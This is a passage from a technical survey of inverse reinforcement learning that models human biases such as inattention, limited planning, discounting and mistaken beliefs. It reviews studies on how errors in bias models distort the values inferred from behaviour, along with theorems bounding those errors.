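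Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, measure how strongly a driver tends to notice or ignore different kinds of object. Their model assumes that at the start of a drive the driver selects a set of objects C to attend to, with probability

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C))

V(C) is the reward the driver would actually earn by planning as if only the objects in C existed, and |C| is the number of objects in C, which represents the effort of attending to them. The last term represents the bias: nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of kind i in C, and λᵢ is positive for kinds that attract attention and negative for kinds the driver tends to ignore. For instance, someone who learned to drive in southern California might have a negative λ for ice.

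The researchers estimate the λs by maximum likelihood. They compute the probability of the observed driving under each possible C, weight it by P(C), and add up the results. They then choose the λs that maximise this sum. The method uses no prior on the λs and assumes the reward function is known.

In a simple grid world, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases, each making 125 drives across 25 layouts. The estimated λs were close to the true values for ice and traffic cones but much less accurate for parked cars. A driver loses 100 points for hitting a parked car, ten times as many as for hitting a cone, so drivers usually attend to parked cars whatever their bias, which makes the bias hard to infer from their driving. A poor estimate does little harm in these layouts, but it could matter where the bias has more effect.

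The researchers then simulated 215 drivers in ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which records real traffic. The simulated drivers had three biases, concerning the position, direction and approach of other vehicles. The method recovered these biases reliably from about 12 minutes of driving per driver, and more data brought little improvement. The surrounding vehicles followed paths recorded from human drivers, but a neural network drove the car under study. The result therefore shows that the method can recover biases the researchers put in, but the method remains to be tested on human drivers.

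Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether standard IRL could account for a driver's failure to notice ice by inferring that the driver likes ice. They let the algorithm add a reward for driving on ice and adjust the driver's noise and discount rate. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes missed the goal. It also largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original had crossed about equally often. In this case, mistaking the bias for a preference made both the predictions and the inferred values less accurate.

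### How far ahead people plan

Someone may see every object and still choose badly because they stop planning too soon. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) treats the amount of planning as the unknown bias parameter and infers it along with the reward function. It uses search algorithms that can stop at any point and still return an answer. A search 20 steps deep passes through every smaller depth, so calculating the likelihood for all 20 depths takes no longer than calculating it for the deepest alone.

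In simulated mazes with five exits, Jacob and colleagues' method predicted 44% of moves in unseen positions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the walkers' planning depths almost perfectly, so the researchers attribute the remaining errors entirely to the inferred rewards.

The gains were much smaller with people. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of moves when it grouped players by rating, compared with 43.8% for a model that fits a different search parameter and 42.1% for one that imitates players without searching. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, the method identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time when it grouped players by skill, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. When it grouped rounds by difficulty, it did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version.

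The inferred amount of planning in chess rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, which suggests it measures something real. But the researchers fitted it separately for each group, so they did not test whether the amount inferred from slow games, adjusted for the time limit, would predict play in fast games. They also knew the players' goal in advance.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models people as planning only part of the way, acting, and then planning again. People who plan like this can commit to a plan that fails, but an observer who allows for their limited planning can infer their goal from the failed attempt.

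### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

The tennis researchers inferred players' beliefs from a task whose goal was clear. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) also use tasks with known rewards to learn what a person believes about the effects of their actions, and then use those beliefs to infer the reward in new tasks.

The two-stage method needs several known tasks. With only one, it could explain any behaviour by attributing to the person a belief that every action will produce the best possible result. In a simulated grid world, the method learned accurate rewards for new tasks from users with badly mistaken beliefs, whereas standard IRL failed. An algorithm that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

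The researchers also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often. Using their method, the researchers found that the players' actions would have made more sense if the game had run more slowly. An assistant then estimated where each player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

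This experiment comes closer to a value test than the others with people, because the players had been told to land between the flags and the assistant helped them do it. It is weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs, since they may have understood the physics but reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues report that the assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would have helped slow players too.

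### When the true bias is not on the list

A longer list of biases makes such mix-ups less likely but can't rule them out. *What are biases, anyway?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that no simple model of bias is universal because the word covers very different kinds of things. The methods above support this view. Discounting changes how people weigh rewards, inattention changes which objects they consider, and limited planning changes when they stop thinking, so a single adjustable number cannot represent all three.

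If the true bias is missing from the model, the fit assigns its effects to another bias, to noise or to the reward function. Suppose the person who left the gym had not known how crowded it would be. Under a model that allows only for discounting, their leaving would look like weak will, and an assistant using that model might push them to exercise that evening when they only needed to know the quiet hours.

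The simulations show that a method works when its family of biases contains the true one, and often that a simpler rival fails on the same data. None of them tests a method on data from a bias that its family lacks. Data from real people come closer to such a test, because a short list of biases is unlikely to describe people fully. In the chess and colour games, the largest gain over a rival that also fitted a parameter to each group was about half a percentage point.

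Tests in new environments are also rare. Reddy and colleagues reused inferred beliefs on new tasks, but the world and its physics stayed the same. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) transferred both preferences and decision parameters between three different games without refitting them. The resulting predictions were usually at least as accurate as those that assumed the players pursued their instructed priorities perfectly. However, the players were language models, and the researchers acknowledge that joint fitting does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

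## Learning the planning process with a neural network

If no list of biases is complete, a researcher can drop the list and try to learn the whole planner from behaviour. Shah and colleagues made the first direct test of this idea in 2019. A later method does better on the same benchmark, and by the end of 2020 Shah had said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2020) that he was not at all convinced the work would matter for aligning very capable AI. The results are still worth studying because the experiment included both a prediction test and a value test, and the two gave sharply different results.

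### Three assumptions

Because of the impossibility theorem, a learner that may choose any planner can end up with any reward function. Shah and colleagues therefore considered three assumptions:

- The person plans in the same way in similar environments.
- The person is close to optimal.
- The observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

Their methods always rely on the first assumption and add one of the other two. The first is hard to state precisely, since a single planner could contain a separate rule for every environment. Shah told Filan that in practice it meant using one neural network for all the environments and relying on the tendency of such networks to learn simple rules. The assumption is also strong, because people may well have different habits for different kinds of task, as the paper concedes.

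### A planner with adjustable weights

The network, called a value iteration network, is built around a textbook planning algorithm. Value iteration works out how good each action is in each state by repeating one update:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The sum is over the possible next states, the maximum is over the actions available there, and γ discounts later rewards. Each round of updates accounts for rewards one step further ahead. On a grid where a move only reaches neighbouring squares, the update is the same calculation at every square, so the convolutional layers used in image recognition can perform it. A value iteration network stacks several rounds and makes the numbers in the calculation adjustable, so it can learn a faulty planner, such as one that underestimates the chance of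 slipping.

The network takes a map w and a reward function r and returns a policy f(w, r). Training minimises the total mismatch with the observed policies:

loss = Σ CE(f(wᵢ, rᵢ), πᵢ)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to what the person did. If the rewards are known, the researcher can hold them fixed and adjust the network's weights, which teaches it the planner. If the planner is known instead, the researcher can fix the weights and adjust the rewards until the network's output matches the behaviour. This second step works because the network is differentiable, meaning the researcher can calculate how a tiny change in any reward would alter the predicted policy.

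The *known-rewards method* first learns the planner on tasks with known rewards, then freezes it and infers the rewards of the remaining tasks.

The *near-optimal-start method* works without known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then uses the trained network to infer provisional rewards for the real demonstrator. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together. The method uses the assumption that people are close to optimal only to set the starting point, so the assumption's influence depends on how long the later training lasts. Filan suggested instead penalising departures from the weights learned from the optimal agent, and Shah agreed that this seemed better.

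### What the learned planners achieved

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 grids. Seven squares in each grid carried a reward or a penalty, and any move could send the demonstrator sideways instead. One demonstrator was optimal, and the other five each had a bias: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sighted planning, overconfidence that a move would go as intended, or underconfidence that it would. A second version of each demonstrator added Boltzmann noise, for a total of twelve.

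Every method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the researchers averaged the results over ten random seeds. The known-rewards method used 7,000 of the demonstrations to learn the planner and inferred rewards for the other 1,000. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network on simulated choices by an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent and then froze it. These two versions assume a planner instead of learning one, but the network makes them imprecise in the same way.

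The value test measured the share of the maximum true reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward function. The table gives averages over the six noiseless demonstrators, the six noisy ones and all twelve. Its last column shows results from the prediction test discussed below.

| Method | Reward earned, no noise | Reward earned, noise | Reward earned, all | Actions predicted after walls moved |
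|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 89.5% | 60% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86.4% | 61% |
| Network assuming Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 79.7% | 59% |
| Network assuming optimality | 87% | 47% | 67.0% | 59% |
| Exact planner | 96% | 48% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Learned planner, no near-optimal start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% | 69% |

On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. Its advantage over assuming optimality came entirely from the noisy demonstrators. When a demonstrator was noisy but otherwise unbiased, the network that assumed optimality earned only 8.5% of the reward, presumably because it treated random steps as deliberate. Without noise, it did as well as the learned planners, even when the demonstrator was biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that these demonstrators usually reach the best square, and that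 identifying this square is enough for an optimal planner to do nearly as well as possible. Shah confirmed to Filan that a good score mostly depended on finding the highest reward on the grid. A score of 89.5% therefore doesn't mean that the method recovered 89.5% of the reward function.

Known rewards helped less than Shah expected. They raised the score by more than 20 points for the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, but for the other ten demonstrators the difference was at most about seven points, in either direction. The paper's explanation is that most of the demonstrators were close to optimal, but the known-rewards method gets no benefit from a near-optimal start.

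The paper's main conclusion is that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network "dwarfs" the gain from learning biases. The evidence for this comes from the optimal demonstrator. For it, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the known-rewards method and 88.5% for the near-optimal start. (The paper's text gives the latter as 86.2%, a figure that its full results assign to a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in alternation. The difference is too small to matter.)

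The full results do not support such a general conclusion. Over all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner averaged 71.9%, well below both learned planners, because it did about as badly on noisy behaviour as the network that assumed optimality. Without noise, where the exact planner's assumption is roughly right, using a network loses about nine points. Learning the planner with some known rewards gains 22 points over assuming optimality and 10 over assuming Boltzmann rationality. The loss from using a network therefore outweighs the gain from learning the planner only for demonstrators without noise.

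The results do not include the fairest comparison, an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann noise. Shah told Filan that such a planner would do better than the network version. If it gained the same nine points, it would roughly match the known-rewards method.

### Good predictions from meaningless rewards

Shah and colleagues moved the walls, left the rewards where they were, and tested how well each method predicted what the demonstrator would do. This is a mild out-of-distribution test, since the planner has to find new routes to the same goals.

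The network that learned the planner and the rewards together without a near-optimal start predicted actions best. It predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 62.0% for the known-rewards method and 63.6% for the near-optimal start. But planning with the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Shah told Filan that the rewards in these grids were fairly symmetric around zero, so planning with a random reward function should earn about nothing.

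By contrast, the exact planner earned 98.1% of the reward for the same demonstrator but predicted only 25.7% of the actions, when guessing among the five possible actions would get 20% right. Several actions are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult for every method. A researcher who chose a method by its predictions would have picked the one with useless rewards over the one with the best.

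A network can predict behaviour well even when its inferred reward map is wrong, because training compares only the network's final output with the behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator wants to reach a bakery and avoid a swamp. The network could mark the bakery 2 and the swamp 9, and learn a planner that heads for squares marked 2. Both the map and the planner are wrong, but together they predict the walk to the bakery. They still predict it after the walls move, because the network keeps using the same map with the same planner. An assistant that treats these numbers as rewards and maximises them will walk into the swamp.

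Starting near optimality prevents this by giving the network a planner that already treats high numbers as desirable. This probably also explains the network's lower accuracy, because without such a start, training can use the map to store whatever helps the forecast. Consistent with this, the network without the near-optimal start earned exactly 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators. Unless the repetition is a mistake, the usefulness of the inferred rewards hardly depended on whose behaviour the network had seen.

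The value test exposes the fault because it pairs the inferred reward function with a different planner from the one learned alongside it. Harder prediction tests of the same kind would not expose the fault.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) reports another gap between prediction and value, in robots that plan with a reward model learned from human preferences. The model's predictions matched 75% to 97% of the held-out preference labels, but when the planner searched harder for behaviour that the model scored highly, the true return fell by up to 76%. With labels from people, the robot opened a drawer in none of 20 runs, although the imitation policy that the search started from had opened it in all 10 of its runs. The learned reward was roughly right on familiar behaviour, but hard search found unfamiliar behaviour that it scored too highly. This is a different problem from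 a planner compensating for a meaningless reward map. Limiting the search according to how much the model's errors varied kept 86% to 94% of the imitation policy's return on two of the tasks.

### Mapping behaviour straight to rewards

The closest successor to the 2019 method does not use a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on pairs of behaviour and known reward functions to infer the reward directly from behaviour. They reran the 2019 benchmark with 30 random seeds. Their network came close to the maximum reward for all twelve demonstrators and matched or beat the known-rewards method on every one. They conjecture that it does better because it avoids two sources of error, the approximate planner and the search for rewards that make that planner reproduce the behaviour. If so, the loss Shah and colleagues found came from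 the way they inferred rewards and is not inherent to learning from data.

The network also inferred useful rewards from misleading behaviour by simulated robot arms. In one test, the arm drew circles around the mirror image of its goal. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means being at the goal, a policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.93, and one trained on the true reward scored 0.96. Three standard methods that imitate the demonstrator or assume it is optimal scored below zero, meaning that their policies moved the arm away from the goal. In another test, the arm reached towards the place where an object should go without picking up the object. A policy trained on the inferred reward still moved the object, scoring 0.82 compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward.

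Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the reward functions consistent with the behaviour, weighted by their probability. The guarantee requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training behaviour. If an arm reached straight for its goal, a network trained only on mirrored arms would probably place the goal on the wrong side of the table. The method can handle almost any bias that appears in its training data alongside known rewards, but it is not guaranteed to handle a new one.

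The method also needs more data than people could easily provide. The robot experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 reward-labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, the score for moving objects after misleading demonstrations fell from 0.78 to 0.02. A variant that learned to output the right actions instead of the rewards still scored 0.70 with the smaller dataset. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which exploits small flaws in an inferred reward function. But the learned actions become wrong as soon as the environment works differently, while a system that has the reward function can plan again.

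### Distributions over whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan replaced Boltzmann rationality with a model that expects people to be consistent. Their *Boltzmann policy distribution* assumes that a person picks a whole policy once, and is more likely to pick a better one:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. Under this model, a mistake in one situation is evidence about what the person will do the next time. The model therefore predicts that the commuter in the earlier example will take the slower route again.

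A distribution over all possible policies is too large to write down, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that receives the current state and a list of random numbers. Each list produces a different policy. They train the network to make these policies rewarding and varied, which requires a reward function but no human data. As a person acts, the model infers which policies fit their actions so far.

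They tested it on recordings of real people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The new model had to adapt to each player within an episode of under three minutes, but it did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate people in those kitchens.

It is less clear how much these forecasts help an assistant. With a simulated partner, assistants trained on the new model did better than those trained on Boltzmann rationality. But giving the assistant a memory of its partner's earlier actions made little difference, even though the forecasts are good because they use those actions. Laidlaw and Dragan think assistants with memory may be harder to train.

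They did not try to infer rewards because the players' goal was known. They argue that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, no one can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. The 2019 results are evidence against this as a general rule, because the exact planner predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions very badly and still recovered nearly all the reward. It remains plausible that better predictions will help when errors are systematic, but only a value test can show whether they do.

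### Combining learned and specified parts

Some recent methods take the middle ground that Shah and colleagues recommended between learning everything and specifying everything. For their driving scenes, Banerjee and colleagues trained one network to drive and simulated inattention by removing objects from its input. The network supplies the planning skill, and a few explicit numbers describe the bias. This limits what the data can change, so the method cannot develop a private code as the unconstrained network did, but it can only find biases of attention. *More Than Irrational* (2025) applies a similar approach to limited memory, which earlier models of bounded planning had mostly left out.

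The strongest evidence with real people comes from *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trained an assistant to help someone build a house in a version of *Minecraft* without being told what the house should look like. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. To infer the goal, the assistant needs a model of how people with a given house in mind would build it, which is a planner in the sense used here. The best models combined imitation of human players, which captured people's habits, with a search for good moves, which made the models competent.

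A simulated builder working alone completed 71% of an unfamiliar house using 200 actions that placed or broke blocks. With the assistant, the builder completed 80% using 158 such actions. In a study with human players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. The players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant and considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation alone. It could also learn from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

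This is a value test, because the experimenters knew which house each player was supposed to build and could measure progress towards it. The test houses were new to the assistant, although they came from the same collection as the training houses. Some of the help required little knowledge of the player, since digging a foundation is useful for almost any house. Players could also see and remove misplaced blocks. The study therefore does not show whether the assistant would correct a systematic mistake that the player failed to notice, or would copy it across the rest of the house.

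## How errors in the bias model distort the inferred values

No model of a person's biases will be exactly right, so anyone who uses one needs to know how accurate it has to be. This is hard to measure with real people, because nobody knows their true reward function and so the inferred one can't be checked against it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people whose biases and rewards they chose.

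They started from the Bellman update, the step that value iteration repeats:

V(s) ← max Σ T(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in state s. Chan and colleagues created each bias by altering one part of the update.

| Part altered | Alteration | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Replace it with an average weighted towards better actions | Boltzmann noise |
| The probabilities T | Raise each to the power n and rescale | Illusion of control if n is above 1, an exaggerated sense of chance if it is below 1 |
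| The probabilities T | Multiply each by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescale | Optimism if ω is positive, pessimism if it is negative |
| The reward r | Compress large gains and losses, and multiply losses by c | Insensitivity to scale, with loss aversion if c is above 1 |
| The sum of present and future reward | Count mainly the largest reward along the way | Caring about the peak of an experience and not its length |
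| The discounting | Lower γ, stop after h updates, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

The simulated people acted in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. An observer was given 64 possible reward functions, including the true one, and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each from up to 30 steps of behaviour. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, which penalises confident mistakes most. Unlike the neural networks of Shah and colleagues, these observers calculated everything exactly, so their scores show how much a good bias model could improve the inference.

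### Worse than not looking

Observers who assumed Boltzmann rationality sometimes inferred biased people's values less accurately than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their prior. Choosing the wrong model also affected accuracy far more than which bias the person had.

In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, observing someone's behaviour makes an estimate of their values less accurate. A distant restaurant is worth 4 to a person, and a nearby snack bar is worth 1. The observer thinks the snack bar is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. The person plans only a few steps ahead, so they never consider the restaurant and go to the snack bar. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would choose the snack bar 5% of the time if it were worth 1, and 50% of the time if it were worth 4. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore cuts the probability of the true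 value from 50% to 9% after one visit, and to less than 0.1% after three. An observer who knows about the short-sightedness stays at 50%, because this person would go to the snack bar either way.

In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still inferred values much more accurately than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon.

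### How a bias can reveal more than rationality

Now suppose the restaurant is still worth 4 and the snack bar is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person goes to the restaurant in both cases, so the observer learns nothing about the snack bar from their choice. Someone who looks only a few steps ahead goes to the snack bar if it is worth 1 and has no reason to if it is worth 0. An observer who knows how far ahead this person looks can therefore learn the snack bar's value from one trip. An assistant would need that value if the restaurant closed.

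Noise can be informative for a similar reason. If one option is worth θ and the other nothing, a rational person picks the first whether θ is 1 or 3. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 95% of the time if θ is 3, so how often they make mistakes shows how much they value the first option. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments a rational person's behaviour carries no information about the reward function, while a Boltzmann-rational person's complete policy identifies it exactly.

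In the random environments, every bias except the distorted sense of gains and losses had at least one strength at which an observer who knew the bias learned more from a biased person than from a rational one. This comparison favours the biases because it uses the best strength of each, and extreme strengths often made inference worse. The advantage also depends on having a precise model of the bias, whereas a rough model is often enough to improve on inference that assumes Boltzmann rationality.

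The researchers found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into a lane between two others. The observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, but those who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if the weight was high enough. The observer's typical probability for the true weight was 50% with the three-step drivers and 25%, no better than guessing, with the seven-step drivers.

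Large improvements in the estimated reward function led to much smaller improvements in driving. Using a different inference method, Chan and colleagues compared the inferred weights with the true ones on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The score was 0.999 for three-step drivers and 0.35 for seven-step drivers. A car that planned with the inferred weights achieved 94% of the best possible result in the first case and 86% in the second. Both sets of figures are probably too high, because the method began its search at the true weights.

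### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether improving a bias model reliably improves the inferred rewards. They describe the reward function by a list of parameters θ and assume the observer picks the θ that makes the observed behaviour most likely. They measure the error in the bias model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model is exactly right. To calculate it, they divide the true probability of each choice by the probability the model gave it, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over the person's choices.

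Their first theorem shows that a small error in the model of a person can badly distort the inferred reward. When actions vary continuously, for any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

For example, someone can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and θ describes which end they prefer. They prefer the low end, but they greatly overrate settings very close to 1. If the only recorded setting is 1, an observer whose model omits this bias infers that they prefer the high end. Narrowing the range of overrated settings brings the person's policy closer to the observer's model, but the observer still infers the wrong preference.

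Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the quirk has to coincide with the exact actions in the data. The range is also so narrow that the person would hardly ever choose a setting inside it.

Their second theorem rules these cases out with two assumptions. One is that a single set of reward parameters fits the person's behaviour best. The other is *strong log-concavity*: as the parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards at a rate of at least some positive number c. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as the reward rises further. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

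(2/c) × D

where D is the KL divergence at the person's true reward function, averaged over the states they visit. With plenty of data, the reasoning is short. Under the assumed model, the inferred parameters fit the choices better than the true parameters do. The improvement can't exceed D, because no model predicts choices better on average than the person's own choice probabilities. Log-concavity means that parameters at a distance d from the best-fitting ones fit worse by at least cd²/2. So cd²/2 is at most D.

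For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with β = 1 and the gap between their values as the unknown parameter, 2/c is about 10 if the gap is at most 1, and about 300 if it can be as large as 5. Someone who almost always picks the better option reveals little about how much better it is, so a small error in the model can change the estimated gap a lot.

Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

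For particular biases, they also limit D itself. If the person discounts with factor γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, then

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

A similar formula covers wrong beliefs about what actions do. Both formulas guarantee that the error disappears as the model approaches the truth, but the limits they give can be very loose. The researchers' grid worlds had five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If a person in these worlds discounted at 0.97, the formula would allow D to be as large as 500. But the inferred reward could not be wrong by more than 2, because the observer only considered values between 1 and 4.

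### Tests of the linear bound

The experiments are more encouraging than these limits. In the three grid worlds, simulated people could walk a dangerous route to a goal worth 3 or stop at a safer place worth 1, and the observer inferred the value of the goal. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew at most linearly with D.

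Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of the Lunar Lander game, where the observer had to infer the landing pad's position from the flight. The simulated players either misjudged the strength of the thrusters or had not finished learning the game.

The researchers also recorded ten human players and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-optimal play would infer the wrong position for the pad. The researchers then improved the observer's model in steps by mixing in more of the imitation network. The error in the inferred position fell as they did so, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model could cause a large error in the inferred reward.

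This is weaker evidence about people than it may seem. The same imitation network stood in for the players and was used to improve the observer's model, so the model was certain to end up exactly right. A researcher improving a model of real people has no exact model to move towards, and might correct one bias while making another worse. The observer was also inferring only a single number. Most of what people value has many more dimensions, so there are more ways for different reward functions to produce similar behaviour.

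### When small errors become large

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, who proved the earlier result about hyperbolic discounters, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They assumed the observer has unlimited data and knows the person's complete policy, so every error comes from the model.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines when a wrong model still leads to a reward function with the right best policies. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, this is guaranteed when, in every state, the person has some chance of taking any action and is most likely to take the best one. The person's mistakes don't have to follow the Boltzmann formula, and a wrong value of β does no harm, but the guarantee fails if there is even one state where the most likely action is not the best one. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, no departure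 from that assumption is safe.

A yes-or-no test can't distinguish a slightly wrong reward function from a disastrous one, so the second analysis in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) requires a distance between reward functions. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers is unsuitable because doubling every reward changes the numbers but not what the person wants. Also, two reward functions with tiny values and opposite signs are close together by this measure, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

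Their distance, called STARC, removes these irrelevant differences first. For a given environment and discount factor, it treats reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by terms that cancel out, like the commuter's bonus for turning towards a bridge and penalty for leaving it. From each set of equivalent functions it takes the smallest and rescales it to length 1. If s(R) is the result, then

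d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If an assistant optimises the wrong function, the person's worst-case loss, as a share of the gap between their best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance.

Using this distance, Skalse and Abate give a necessary and sufficient condition for a model such as Boltzmann rationality to keep the error below a chosen limit. The condition is that the biased person behaves exactly like someone who fits the model and whose reward function is within that limit of the true one. The shopper who forgets delivery charges behaves like an attentive shopper who doesn't mind paying them. Treating the forgetful shopper as attentive is safe only if the charges are a small part of what they care about.

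### Three ways to go wrong

Many plausible errors fail this condition, including small errors in the observed choice probabilities. Someone with β = 1 who picks tea over coffee 50.5% of the time prefers tea by 0.02. An observer who estimates the share at 49.5% will infer a preference for coffee, at a distance of 1 from the truth. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward function can guarantee a distance below 1 against all such small errors. Excluding reward functions with very small values doesn't help, because large terms may cancel and leave a tiny preference. However, the tea drinker has little at stake, and the distance is large because it measures losses relative to the most this person could gain or lose.

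A wrong discount factor can do more damage. Suppose a traveller with a discount factor of 0.95 can go straight to their destination, which is worth 1, or take a detour, which is worth 0. A bonus of 950 is then added for entering the detour, along with a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. Discounted by one step, the penalty also counts as 950, so the traveller still goes straight. At a discount factor of 0.94, however, the penalty counts as only 940, so the detour is worth 10 and becomes the better choice.

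An observer who assumes 0.94 sees the same behaviour with or without the added terms, so they infer the same reward function in both cases. But the two true reward functions have different best routes at 0.94, so the observer must be wrong about at least one of them.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for any two different discount factors, however close, in any environment where actions make a difference. In these cases, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. They describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated reward functions. By their formula, unrelated functions are about 0.71 apart, but 0.5 is still a large error. The result covers optimal and Boltzmann-rational planners, and should cover most others that discount exponentially. It matters in practice because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and estimates of how people discount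 vary widely.

The same holds for a wrong model of the environment. For example, a step to the right on a slippery floor could take a walker straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 3 for moving straight right and 0 for each diagonal. Another gives −3 for moving straight right and 3 for each diagonal. The average reward for a step to the right is 1 under both, so the walker behaves identically. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the same step would earn 3 under the first function and −3 under the second. An observer who wrongly believes that the floor is dry therefore can't tell whether the walker likes or dislikes going right.

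### Why the two conclusions differ

The theorems are compatible because their assumptions differ. The traveller's two reward functions produce identical behaviour, so no single set of parameters fits best. This violates the first assumption of Hong and colleagues, who treat such ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that nobody has established whether strong log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring error by the plain distance between parameters, since parameters can be close and still give reversed rankings.

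Their own result has the opposite weakness, because a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, however implausible the pair. In the traveller example, the added bonus and penalty have to be at least 100 times as large as the difference between the two routes. If the observer's discount factor were wrong by 0.001 instead of 0.01, they would have to be 1,000 times as large. If the observer had good reason to exclude such large cancelling terms, a smaller error in the discount factor would do less damage, which is the pattern Hong and colleagues saw in their experiments.

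Skalse and Abate accept that excluding some reward functions may restore the guarantees, provided the true one is not excluded. In the extreme case where only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policy is best, so getting it wrong is harmless.

How accurate a bias model must be therefore depends on what the observer already knows about the person's values. In Lunar Lander the observer knew everything except the position of the pad, and in the random environments it had only 64 reward functions to choose from. A roughly correct model was usually good enough there. A household assistant that has to discover what someone cares about knows far less at the start, so these experiments are weak evidence about whether a roughly correct model would be good enough for it. The worst-case theorems don't settle this either, because they prove that large errors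 are possible but don't show how often they occur.

### A model that is accurate only where it was fitted

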